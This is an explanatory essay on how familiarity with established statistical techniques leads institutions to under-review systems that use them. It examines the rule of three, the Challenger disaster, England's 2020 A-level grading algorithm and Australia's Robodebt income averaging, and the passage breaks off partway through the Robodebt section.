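# When familiarity with a statistical technique hides its risk

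## Why institutions treat familiar techniques as low-risk

Familiarity-based fast-tracking means giving a system less review because people have used its technique, or a similar system, before. Lawmakers do this when they decide which methods a rule should cover, and government departments and companies do it when they decide which of their own projects to review closely. It affects many automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or helps make decisions about people, whether or not it counts as AI. Simple or long-used methods played a part in several notorious failures of such systems, including England's 2020 A-level grades, the Australian welfare-debt scheme Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

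The reasoning behind fast-tracking runs roughly as follows:

1. Experts understand the technique well.
2. Organisations have used it for a long time without a known disaster.
3. So this system, which relies on the technique, needs little review.

The two premises describe a technique, but the conclusion is about a whole system. A technique is the method of calculation inside a system, such as averaging, regression or a neural network. The system also includes how the output is used, which means what it decides, for whom, at what scale and with what chance of correction. An online shop might run a regression on its customers' past purchases to choose which shoes to show them. A bank might run the same kind of regression on the same kind of records to decide who gets a mortgage. A mistake by the shop makes a customer scroll for another second, while a mistake by the bank can keep a family from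 buying a house, and the family may never learn why.

A long record can also hide the gap between a system's group accuracy and its individual accuracy. Group accuracy is how closely the results match reality in total or on average, and individual accuracy is how often the result is right for a particular person. If ten friends split a £300 restaurant bill evenly, each pays £30 and the total is right. But the friend who had a £12 salad and the one who had a £55 steak have both paid the wrong amount, and checking the total wouldn't reveal that.

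Regression fits a formula, usually a weighted sum, to past cases. The formula is then used to predict an unknown fact, such as the price of a house, from known ones, such as its floor area and postcode. Machine learning is the wider family of methods in which a computer works out the pattern from examples. These range from simple methods such as regression to complicated ones such as neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of weighted sums. A risk score is a number estimating how likely a case is to contain an error or fraud. An agency can produce one with a neural network, a regression, or a list of points that an official wrote down by hand.

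### The case for lighter review

Institutions have good reasons to fast-track familiar techniques. Reviewers are scarce, and an agency that gave every spreadsheet formula the scrutiny due to a new neural network would probably review everything badly. Statisticians also know how the older methods fail, so a competent reviewer knows what to look for. Regression, for example, gives misleading results when it is applied to cases unlike those in its data, when a few extreme values distort the fitted line, or when conditions change after the data were collected.

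The physicist Richard Feynman made the same point about engineering in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the official inquiry into the loss of NASA's space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart during its ascent in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Builders of aircraft engines, he explained, usually test the materials first, then parts such as bearings, then the whole engine, so that by the end they know how each piece fails. NASA had its shuttle engine designed and put together all at once, so when cracks turned up in the turbine blades, finding the cause was slow and expensive.

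A track record is evidence too. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running the shuttle's main engines, 13 of them in the first half. Failures became rarer as engineers found and fixed faults. For solid-fuel rockets, he cited a safety officer's tally of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25, and suggested that 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for designs past their first few launches. Maturity therefore roughly halved the estimated failure rate, which was far too small a reduction to justify the 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle that NASA's managers gave.

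### How much a clean record proves

What if the record contains no failures at all? Suppose each use of a system fails with probability *p*, and the system has run *n* times without failing. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a clean run would be a surprise, so one can ask how large *p* could be before the chance of a clean run dropped below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which leaves

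*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent uses without failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some surgeons were reporting zero deaths from the then-fashionable keyhole operations. They give the rule for *n* above 30.

If a system has been used 300 times without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. In a scheme that covers 400,000 people, 1% is 4,000 people. Lowering the limit to 40 people would take 30,000 uses without a failure. NASA's managers would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support their estimate of 1 in 100,000 from flight experience alone. At one launch a day, that would take more than 800 years.

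An upper limit is a poor best guess, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, argues that analysts who use such limits in later decisions out of caution can decide badly, and that they should include what they already know in the estimate. It favors a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior (a statement of how plausible each failure rate seemed beforehand) and updates it with the technique's record. The result still depends on the prior. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally plausible, 300 clean uses give an expected rate of 1 in 302, or about 1,300 people in the scheme of 400,000. Another standard prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives about half that. Someone with good grounds for trusting the technique could defend an even lower rate, and this is the sound part of the case for fast-tracking,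 provided those grounds concern failures in this use.

All of these figures also hold only if the events are independent, have two possible outcomes and have a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of the rule, from a business statistics textbook. For an automated decision system, that means the past uses must be the same as the new one, the cases must be independent, and somebody must have been likely to notice a failure.

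Software can easily violate the assumption of independence, because one mistaken line of code affects every case that passes through it. If the 300 cases came from ten offices, and all the cases in an office are right or wrong together, the record contains only ten independent trials. For ten trials without an error, the exact upper limit on the error rate is about 26%, or some 104,000 people.

Unnoticed failures similarly weaken the evidence from a clean record. If only one wrong decision in ten comes to light, the 1% limit after 300 uses without a known failure applies only to visible failures. The limit on all failures is 10%, or 40,000 people. Public agencies should probably worry about this most, since a person who gets a wrong decision often cannot see how the office reached it and may simply pay.

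The probability of failure does not stay constant when a design is put to a new use, as the shuttle's boosters show. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the contractor Morton Thiokol based its design on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built, hoping to avoid new design problems, save time and cut costs. Both rockets consisted of steel segments with rubber rings, called O-rings, sealing the joints. In the Titan, the insulation of one segment fitted tightly against the next, and the O-ring only had to stop any gas that got past. In the shuttle booster, the O-rings had to take the main force of the combustion pressure, with only some putty in front of them, so the Titan's successful flights were evidence only of how O-rings performed under a lighter load. The shuttle joint was also longer, so it bent more, and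 NASA planned to reuse each casing up to 20 times.

### Do people relax about hazards they know?

Psychologists have studied how familiarity affects judgments of risk since the 1970s, with mixed results. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated the benefits of each, and others rated the risk of dying from it. Everyone then judged how much safer each would have to be to become acceptable and scored it on nine scales, including how new the risk is, how well scientists and the people exposed understand it, and how much dread it provokes.

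The nine scales reduced to two dimensions. One, which the researchers later called unknown risk, covers hazards that are new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. The other, dread risk, covers hazards that feel catastrophic, fatal and out of control. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) presented this research as a way to help regulators anticipate how the public will respond to a hazard. An earlier review, *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, listed familiarity and knowledge among the factors that seem to influence which risks people accept.

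The correlations, however, give little support to the idea that familiar things feel safe. In *What makes risk acceptable*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study in 2013 with 75 people from across the United States and compared the two sets of results. In the 1978 data, newness had almost no correlation with perceived risk (r = 0.05). Only dread and the severity of the consequences correlated with it.

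In 2013 newness did matter, once Fox-Glassman and Weber controlled for the other eight scales. Each one-point step towards "new" went with a rise of 14.4 points in perceived risk, and the highest average rating was 77. But a one-point step towards being known precisely by the people exposed went with a rise of 17.3 points. Handguns and smoking are familiar hazards, yet they were rated among the riskiest items on the list, and knowing a hazard well can include knowing that it kills people. With nine overlapping scales and only 30 items, neither coefficient deserves much weight.

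The better evidence for a familiarity effect is that the share of judgements calling the current level of risk acceptable rose from 40% in 1978 to 66% in 2013. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of these risks had really fallen and that people had grown used to them. Their design cannot separate these two explanations, and the 1978 Oregon group may have been stricter to begin with.

These volunteers are also very different from a government department. Slovic and colleagues report that experts, unlike the public, judge riskiness mainly by expected deaths per year, and people who approve systems for a living may judge more like the experts. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected at the time that questionnaires of this kind ignore the social processes that determine which risks a society fears. That objection seems right for institutions,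 because an agency's view of a risk is formed and recorded through its forms, precedents and meetings, which a survey of individuals does not cover.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the forms and meetings from the years before the Challenger disaster, partly through records in the National Archives in Washington. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) summarises her findings for firefighters.

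Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches. The engineers worked out that a second ring would back up the main ring if it failed, and they judged the damage acceptable. Vaughan regards this first acceptance as the critical decision because it became a precedent for later risk assessments. In the process she calls the normalisation of deviance, people reinterpret a sign that the design is not working as predicted until they see it as normal.

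The signs were easy to misread as they came in. Some were mixed, with damage on one flight and then several clean ones. Others looked weak, such as a January 1985 launch after three freezing nights. It produced the worst damage up to then, but the engineers had no proof that cold was the cause and did not expect such a cold spell again. By mid-1985 every flight had erosion. The engineers had changed a procedure knowing this would cause more erosion, so the increase reassured them that they understood the joint.

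The group kept its failure count at zero, as the rule of three requires, by changing what counted as a failure, a practice Feynman harshly criticized. Tests had shown that a ring would fail if cut to a depth of one radius, and since the erosion had reached only a third of that, officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that a new bridge has no safety factor if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam, because the beam was never supposed to crack. He found the same habit in the engine programme, where some argued that a cracked turbine blade was not a failure as long as it had not broken off.

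Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F the night before the Challenger launch. NASA's managers launched anyway. The Presidential Commission blamed bad management under pressure to keep to the schedule. Vaughan partly disagrees. She found that the managers had followed every launch rule, and that the engineers who objected that night had for years recommended flying even though they knew about the damage. She describes what happened as conformity and as a mistake any organisation could make.

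Money and haste also mattered, however. By Vaughan's own account, NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a vehicle that would largely pay for itself, and everyone felt the pressure of the schedule. NASA later lost a second shuttle to another long-tolerated fault, foam breaking off the fuel tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) described the same drift, in which past experience worked like an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit each larger problem. But the Board thought the schedule and the tight budget were equally influential. Familiarity also did not reassure everyone. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, had called the unmodified joint unacceptable in 1977, before any shuttle flew.

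Challenger therefore supports the claim that an organisation can come to treat survival as proof of safety within a few years, without anyone breaking a rule. We can't infer from it how often this happens, because Vaughan started from a disaster, and organisations that tolerate an anomaly for years without harm are not investigated as NASA was.

### Three forms of fast-tracking

NASA declared the shuttle "operational" after its fourth flight, and according to Vaughan, developmental testing then became impossible. Laws commonly fast-track established products in a similar way, exempting them from some or all of the checks a new product would face. Inferring safety from a track record is most justified in these cases because the record belongs to the product itself, but the inference holds only while the product and its use stay the same.

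Thiokol's borrowing from the Titan is closer to approval by resemblance, in which a new system gets lighter review because it is like an older one. Many medical devices reach the market this way, and new AI models can now skip some tests on similar grounds. Because the record belongs to the older system, someone has to show that the new one shares whatever made the older one safe, which for the Titan joint was the insulation in front of the O-ring. If each new system can also be approved for its resemblance to the last one approved, small differences can accumulate, as the accepted damage to the O-rings did.

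Lawmakers can also leave old methods outside a rule's scope. A law on AI, for instance, might define AI to exclude averaging or ordinary regression, regardless of what the output is used to decide. Under that law, nobody would have to register the system, test it or report its errors, so the agency that runs it could use it for years without learning its failure rate.

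## The 2020 A-level grading algorithm in England

In August 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used schools' past results to grade about 275,000 A-level students who had not sat exams. No law exempted the calculation from testing. Ofqual compared eleven versions of it, consulted the public and published a 319-page technical report, but the government abandoned the grades four days after students received them.

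A-levels are the exams that pupils in England usually take at 18, most often in three subjects. Passing grades run from A* down to E, and a pupil who falls short of an E gets a U, for ungraded. Universities often make offers that depend on particular grades, so a pupil can lose a place by a single grade.

### Teachers' grades and the minister's instruction

The Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled the summer's exams on 18 March because of Covid-19. On 31 March he directed Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that the spread of grades was similar to earlier years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes what schools had to submit for each pupil in each subject: a teacher-assessed grade, meaning the grade the pupil would most likely have got in the exam, and the pupil's place in a rank order of everyone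 taking the subject at the school.

Ofqual wanted the ranking because people compare two things more reliably than they judge one thing against an abstract standard. A teacher can overrate a whole class and still rank its students in the right order. In earlier research, about half of teachers' predictions were exactly right, a third were too high and a sixth too low, while the correlation between predicted and actual grades was between 0.76 and 0.85.

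The teachers' grades, which arrived in June, were far higher than the previous year's results. Teachers gave 13.9% of entries an A*, compared with 7.7% in the 2019 exams, and 37.7% an A or better, compared with 25.2%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how their pupils would do on a good day. That may be fair to any one pupil, but every year some pupils have a bad day, and nobody can tell in advance which ones, so giving everyone a good-day grade raises the national results sharply.

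Ofqual decided that, except in small classes, a school's past results would largely determine how many of each grade it got, and the teachers' ranking of students would determine who got them. The teachers' grades played no part in the larger classes. Ofqual could instead have started from those grades and corrected only the implausible ones. In its consultation, 54% of responses agreed with putting more weight on the statistics.

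### From a school's past to a pupil's grade

Ofqual called its method the Direct Centre Performance model, "centre" being its word for a school or college. For each subject at each school, the calculation went as follows:

1. Take the grades that the school's pupils got in the subject in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and work out what share of them reached each grade or better. Call this share *c*.
2. Sort pupils across the country into ten bands by their average result in GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16, and record how each band went on to do in this A-level.
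3. Use that national table to predict what share of the school's 2017–2019 pupils would reach the grade (*p*) and what share of its 2020 pupils would (*q*).
4. Adjust the school's history by the difference. The predicted share for 2020 is *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*), where *r* is the proportion of pupils with usable GCSE records, taken from whichever period has the lower proportion.
5. Hand out grades down the rank order, so that the numbers match the predicted shares as closely as whole pupils allow.
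6. Give each pupil an imaginary mark based on their position, then set the grade boundaries nationally, so that pupils close to a boundary can move up or down until the subject's results fit the national prediction.

In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7% of a school's past pupils had got an A*. Its 2020 pupils had better GCSE results, and the national table predicted A*s for 6.5% of them, against 5.2% of the earlier group. With *r* at 0.89, the prediction for 2020 became 6.7 + 0.89 × 1.3, or about 7.9%. This gave an A* to the top three of the school's 35 pupils in the subject, and the pupil ranked last got a U.

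FFT Education Datalab (2020), a research group that analyses school results, immediately objected that the adjustment in step 4 relied on national rates and ignored how much progress a particular school's pupils usually make, so it would lower results at schools where pupils progress well. A reader replied that a school's usual advantage would cancel out of *q* − *p*. That seems right for a school whose intake has not changed, since *q* then equals *p*, the adjustment is zero and the school keeps its past results. The objection has more force where the intake did change, because the national table may overstate or understate the effect of that change at an unusual school.

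The model also did not account for whether a school was improving. Ofqual had found from GCSE results for 2015 and 2016 that only 0.8% of schools improved by more than the national change in both years, so it had little reason to expect a trend to continue. If a school had replaced a bad physics teacher in 2019, the model would not have raised its 2020 physics grades to reflect better teaching.

### The last pupil in a class of 20

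Suppose a school entered 60 pupils for A-level history between 2017 and 2019, and three of them failed. In 2020 it has a class of 20 with the same spread of GCSE results, so the adjustment is zero.

| Grade | Pupils, 2017–2019 | Share | Pupils, 2020 | Ranks, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 3 | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| A | 9 | 15% | 3 | 2–4 |
| B | 15 | 25% | 5 | 5–9 |
| C | 18 | 30% | 6 | 10–15 |
| D | 9 | 15% | 3 | 16–18 |
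| E | 3 | 5% | 1 | 19 |
| U | 3 | 5% | 1 | 20 |

One in 20 pupils failed in earlier years, so one of these 20 fails now, the one the teacher ranked last. The teacher may have expected that pupil to get a D, but the algorithm ignores teachers' grades for a class this big. Step 6 probably wouldn't help either. Ofqual's formula gives the pupil an imaginary mark of 50, and an E starts at 100 before the national adjustment, so the boundary would have to fall by half a grade for the pupil to pass.

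With a fail rate of one in 20, the number of fails still varies between classes of 20. If each pupil independently had a 5% chance of failing, about 36% of such classes would have no fails, 38% would have one and 26% would have two or more. The model gives every class exactly one fail. Over a thousand classes the total would be about right, which is group accuracy. But in more than a third of the classes a pupil would fail who would have passed the exam, and in about a quarter at least one pupil would pass who would have failed it. These figures assume that the teacher's ranking is perfect.

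Rounding could give a pupil a fail (a U) in a subject with no recent fails at the school. FFT Education Datalab published real figures for a class of 27 in a subject where nobody at the school had got a U in the previous three years. After the GCSE adjustment, the predicted share of Us was 2.3%, or about 0.6 of a pupil. This was rounded up to one, so one pupil got a U.

A similar problem could affect the strongest pupils. If nobody at a school had got an A* in the previous three years and the intake was the same as before, the predicted share of A*s was zero. Even the best pupil the school had ever taught could then get one only if the national grade boundary fell far enough.

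### Small classes and generous grades

Three years of results from classes of four are a poor guide to how the next four pupils will do, and Ofqual accepted that no statistical model could grade such small groups reliably. It measured group size by the harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low, of the number of pupils taking the subject at the school in 2020 and the number who had taken it over the three earlier years. If this average was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, Ofqual used only the model's prediction. In between, it combined the two on a sliding scale.

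For a class of 8 at a school that had 24 pupils in the subject over the earlier years, the harmonic mean is 2/(1/8 + 1/24) = 12. The teachers' grades therefore get a weight of (15 − 12)/(15 − 5), or 30%, and the model's prediction gets the other 70%. For a school with a steady 10 pupils a year, the harmonic mean is 15, so the teachers' grades get no weight. On 2019 figures, about 18% of A-level entries came from groups with a harmonic mean of 15 or less.

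Because teachers' grades were generous, pupils in small classes tended to do better. Ofqual had expected this. It could have kept national results on target by lowering grades in larger classes, but it thought that unfair and let the overall results rise.

The effect varied widely across subjects. In Latin, 72% of schools had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades outright, and the share of entries graded A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In maths, where 9% of schools had such small classes, the excess was 0.4 points. The clearest evidence comes from pupils who took both maths and further maths, a harder course with smaller classes. In 2019, 73% of them got a higher grade in maths than in further maths. In 2020 only 57% did, and it's hard to think of a reason other than the rule for small classes.

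The effect also varied by type of school. The share of grades at A or better rose from 43.9% to 48.6% at fee-paying schools, from 19.8% to 21.8% at comprehensives, and from 20.5% to 20.8% at sixth-form and further education colleges. In relative terms, the share rose by about a tenth at both fee-paying schools and comprehensives, and hardly at all at the colleges. This is probably due in large part to class size, since fee-paying schools tend to teach small groups and colleges large ones. Changes do differ between types of school every year, as Ofqual said in response, but the gap between the biggest and smallest change grew from 2.7 percentage points in 2019 to 4.4 in 2020.

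### What was familiar and what was new

Much of this method was old. Every year Ofqual tries to keep grades at the same standard as the year before, on the principle that similar year groups should get similar results. Exam boards use the same kind of national table, built from GCSE results, to predict how many pupils should reach the key grades in each subject. Ofqual described the tables as well established and cited several earlier studies of them.

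Schools already used similar tables to measure value added, which is whether their pupils made more progress than pupils elsewhere with the same earlier results. The Association of School and College Leaders (ASCL), which represents head teachers, published a guide for its members called *Comparing the awarded grades in June 2020 with other calculations*. In it, ASCL called Ofqual's model "fundamentally similar" to these tables and expected the two to give similar answers in most cases. The differences it listed were technical, such as how each method matches pupils to their earlier results and whether it adjusts each grade separately.

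In an ordinary year, though, an exam board uses the tables only to predict roughly how many As to expect. Senior examiners read scripts near the likely boundary, the board sets the mark that earns an A, and each pupil's grade depends on the marks they scored. Boards normally check their results against the predictions only where more than 500 pupils have matching GCSE records, because the predictions are less reliable for smaller groups. In 2020 there were no scripts or marks, so grades depended on the school's past results and each pupil's place in the rank order, in groups that could be as small as ten a year.

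The progress tables are used to judge schools, so a mistake in one could embarrass a head teacher but couldn't deprive a pupil of a university place. ASCL had given schools a toolkit for working out grades from the tables. Schools could change the mix of grades to fit their actual pupils, provided that the average grade and, in GCSE subjects, the share of passes at grade 4 or above stayed the same. A school with no failing pupils that year could have used the toolkit to change a fail to another grade, but Ofqual's model had no such step.

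Ofqual knew that the school-level calculation differed from the yearly national predictions, and said so in its report. It also stressed, correctly, that a pupil's own GCSE results never dictated that pupil's grade. But a pupil's grade now depended on other people's results, and decades of using the tables to set standards for whole subjects had provided no evidence of how well that would work.

### Tests on the 2019 results

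The 2020 exams were cancelled, so Ofqual and the exam boards tested the model on 2019 grades. They gave each version results from before 2019, had it predict the 2019 grades, and counted how often the prediction matched the pupil's actual grade. The first round tested all eleven versions in a few subjects, including A-level biology, French, drama and religious studies.

The simple Direct Centre Performance models matched or beat the alternatives and were easier to run and explain. Several of the alternatives were regressions, some of them elaborate, and the most complicated ones failed to converge for some subjects. Ofqual therefore had good grounds for choosing the technique it did.

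Ofqual then ran the chosen model on 55 A-level subjects. In 51 of them, more than 90% of the model's grades were within one grade of the correct grade, excluding schools with fewer than 10 entries in the subject. This result is weaker than it sounds, because giving every pupil in the country a B would have been within one grade for about 68% of entries in 2019. The model got the exact grade right less than 80% of the time in every A-level subject on Ofqual's charts. Accuracy also generally fell as classes got smaller.

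The most serious limit of the tests is that they ranked pupils by their real exam marks, because nobody had collected teachers' rank orders in 2019. With a perfect ranking and the right set of grades for the school, the model gives almost every pupil the right grade, so the errors in the tests came almost entirely from predicting the wrong set of grades. In 2020 the model relied on teachers' rankings, and ranking 40 pupils from three teaching groups during a lockdown must have been difficult. Teachers' ranking mistakes added further errors, and no test measured how many.

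Ofqual replied that ordinary exams misgrade people too. It compared the model's exact-match rates with an earlier study of how often examiners' marking produces the grade a senior examiner would have given, and found similar ranges. The comparison is useful because people overestimate how precise exam grades are. However, as Ofqual noted, it assumes that the model received correct rank orders, while the exam figures reflect actual marking. A pupil who suspects a marking error can also ask for the script to be checked again.

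### Results day and the reversal

Students got their grades on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. About 25,000 entries fell by two grades or more. Nationally, 27.6% of entries got an A or better, compared with 25.2% the year before. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of what the teacher had submitted, but that figure includes most of the lowered grades.

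Appeals were meant to correct the mistakes, but only a school could appeal, and only on limited grounds, such as an error in the data or past results that were a poor guide to the 2020 pupils. A pupil who thought the teacher had ranked them too low could not challenge the ranking. Pupils could also sit exams in the autumn, but these would be too late for most people hoping to start university that term.

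In July the House of Commons Education Committee raised concerns about fairness to disadvantaged pupils and pressed Ofqual to publish its model. Ofqual explained the outline but, according to ASCL, held back the fine details until results day because schools could have used them to work out their results early. Scotland published its own adjusted grades on 4 August and withdrew them a week later. Williamson responded by promising that pupils in England could use mock exam results in an appeal. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them the same day.

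On 17 August the government gave way, and each pupil in England received the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

### Was the model biased?

Many people believed that the model was biased against poorer pupils. Ofqual had checked for this twice, first in the 2019 tests and then in the 2020 grades, and found no evidence of bias. Its figures mostly support that finding. The gap in the share of entries graded A or better between pupils from the richest and poorest thirds of neighbourhoods was 7.6 points in 2019 and 7.3 in 2020. The gap between pupils eligible for free school meals, a rough marker of low family income, and other pupils widened from 6.1 points in 2019 to 7.1 in 2020, though it had been 6.7 in 2018. The 2020 free-meal pupils also had slightly weaker GCSE results than the 2019 group, which may account for the change.

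These checks test whether the model reproduced the usual gaps between groups, which it was almost certain to do because it started from schools' usual results. A very strong pupil at a weak school could lose two grades without changing the average for poorer pupils, as long as other poorer pupils' grades rose to offset the loss. Ofqual also found that in GCSE English language, schools' actual results changed more between 2018 and 2019 than the model's predictions did. Ofqual took this as a sign that attainment gaps would not widen, but it also suggests that the model missed some real changes at individual schools.

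Using teachers' grades instead also harmed some pupils. Teachers were more generous at some schools than at others, so a school that followed the instructions strictly would have put its own pupils at a disadvantage to those at a school that didn't. After the reversal, at least 37.7% of entries had an A or better, and pupils from 2019 who had deferred university had to compete with them. Still, Ofqual had written that grading a significant proportion of students too low would have far more serious consequences than grading them too high, because students needed the grades to move on. On that reasoning, the reversal probably did less harm than keeping the algorithm's grades would have, at least for the pupils of 2020.

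Much of the blame belongs to the instruction Ofqual was following. Teachers had put 37.7% of entries at A or better, and the minister wanted something close to the previous year's 25.2%. Any method that met that target, however new or clever, had to take an A or A* away from about one entry in eight, and the choice of model mainly affected which entries lost them.

### The statistics regulator's review

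The Office for Statistics Regulation (2020), which oversees official statistics in the UK, received enquiries about the models. On 12 August, the day before the results, it replied that it did not regulate how public bodies use models in their operations. Two days later, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked it to review the models and how the exam regulators had put them in place.

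The Office for Statistics Regulation's review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (March 2021), found that the people involved had acted with honesty and integrity, and that any model would have struggled to win public trust in the circumstances. The people involved had little time, limited data and no earlier attempt to learn from. All four UK nations used models that differed in detail, and all four ended up reissuing grades based on what schools had submitted, so it is hard to blame any feature peculiar to Ofqual's formula.

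The review did criticise the regulators for placing a lot of confidence in a model's ability to predict a single grade for each person while holding national standards steady, and for not fully communicating how uncertain the results were. It also found that professional statisticians had reached little agreement on the method, and that a wider range of outside experts could have challenged it. Most checks on the results covered totals and averages. Few people looked at individual grades before results day, although the review considered large drops from a teacher's prediction a predictable source of concern.

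In its review, the Office for Statistics Regulation argued that the public accepts the use of statistics in setting grade boundaries in a normal year because the process is well established, even though people may not understand it well. The 2020 model looked new and machine-led, and people distrusted it. This distrust and Ofqual's extensive scrutiny suggest that the model was not simply accepted because it resembled something old. But Ofqual looked most carefully at national standards and gaps between groups, which it examines every year, and familiarity probably helps to explain why individual grades got so much less attention.

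The review did not examine individual students' results either, according to the regulator's page about the project, *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models* (2020). Nobody can determine exactly how many of the 281,000 lowered grades were wrong, because the pupils never sat the exams.

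## Robodebt and income averaging in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's fortnightly incomes, although the actual figures were on payslips and in employers' records. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, took the income an employer had reported for someone and divided it evenly across the fortnights of the period. This simple division is called income averaging. If the result was higher than the person had declared, and they could not show it was wrong, the department demanded money back. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

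### A fortnightly benefit and a yearly income

Australian law sets income-support payments fortnight by fortnight. Recipients report their earnings for each fortnight, and the payment falls as earnings rise, so people get help in the fortnights when they earn little. The tax office's records in those years were much less detailed. Employers reported each worker's total earnings, with employment dates that could be as vague as the whole financial year (July to June in Australia). These records could suggest that someone had earned more than they declared, but could not show when they had earned it.

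Suppose a person earns A$2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights from July to December, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging the year's A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person seems to have failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

In 2012–13 a person on Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment benefit, could earn A$62 a fortnight without losing anything (the free area). The payment then fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$62 and A$250, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that (the taper). On A$1,000 the reduction is

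0.5 × (250 − 62) + 0.6 × (1,000 − 250) = 94 + 450 = A$544.

A single person without children received roughly A$495 a fortnight, so the reduction cancels the whole payment. Over 13 fortnights the person appears to owe about A$6,400, or about A$7,000 with the scheme's 10% penalty, but actually owes nothing. This calculation leaves out the Working Credit, a small allowance that would slightly lower the false debt. Averaging gets the yearly total exactly right even though all 26 fortnightly figures are wrong, which is close to the largest possible gap between group and individual accuracy.

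Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford recounts in The Conversation that Amato had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit. Exact dates from the employer could have prevented the false debt in the example, because the system often averaged income over whatever period the employer reported.

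Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. Someone who spent the whole year on Newstart and earned A$500 every second fortnight should have lost A$244 of benefit in each of those fortnights and nothing in the others. Averaging treats those earnings as A$250 every fortnight, which reduces the benefit by A$94 each fortnight, or A$188 over two. If that person had declared nothing, averaging would have understated the debt.

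### Averaging before 2015

For more than 30 years, Australian welfare agencies had matched their records against other agencies' income data and sometimes averaged the result, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). In that period, a mismatch only started an inquiry. Each year the department selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, according to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient, and if necessary made the employer supply detailed pay records.

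Officers averaged income only when all this had failed to settle the matter. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes averaging as relatively rare. Recipients usually agreed to it, and other information, such as their confirmation that they had earned a regular wage, suggested that the result would be reliable. There were about 20,000 reviews a year, so officers can't have used averaging in more cases than that each year, and they probably used it in far fewer.

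The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the old practice apparently produced few overestimates and even fewer complaints. But under that practice, an experienced officer had already looked for better evidence before averaging, so its decent record is little guide to how averaging performs on its own.

### What the scheme changed

By late 2014 the department was receiving mismatches for about 260,000 people a year but had the staff to review only about 30,000. It proposed to work through the backlog of 866,857 possible overpayments for the three financial years from 2010 to 2013. An internal email of November 2014 described the new method as an automated debt calculation "without verification from employers". The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this proposal.

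The department could now treat an unconfirmed figure from the tax office as proof of a debt. If a recipient did not reply, or replied without evidence that the department accepted, the system averaged the figure and raised a debt. Officers no longer had to ask the employer first. The recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

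People could end up with the same debt whether they answered the letter or ignored it. According to the Royal Commission's overview, some people logged on and confirmed the employer's name and the amount, because the amount was their income for the year. Nobody had warned them that the system would then average it over the whole period. Others had moved house since they were on benefit and never received the letter.

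When the online system went into full operation in September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. The old reviews had concentrated on the most suspicious files, so the new ones reached people less likely to have been overpaid by much.

### Did officials cite the long history as reassurance?

Officials defended averaging as established practice, at first mostly to one another, then publicly once the scheme was in trouble. In June 2014 Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch, wrote a minute proposing wider use of averaging. He acknowledged that policy allowed it only as a last resort, but he did not treat the law as an obstacle. Ryman and his manager, Scott Britton, later explained that averaging had "always been used" to calculate debts. Both the Royal Commission and the National Anti-Corruption Commission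 accepted that the two men honestly saw no difference in principle between the old averaging and the new.

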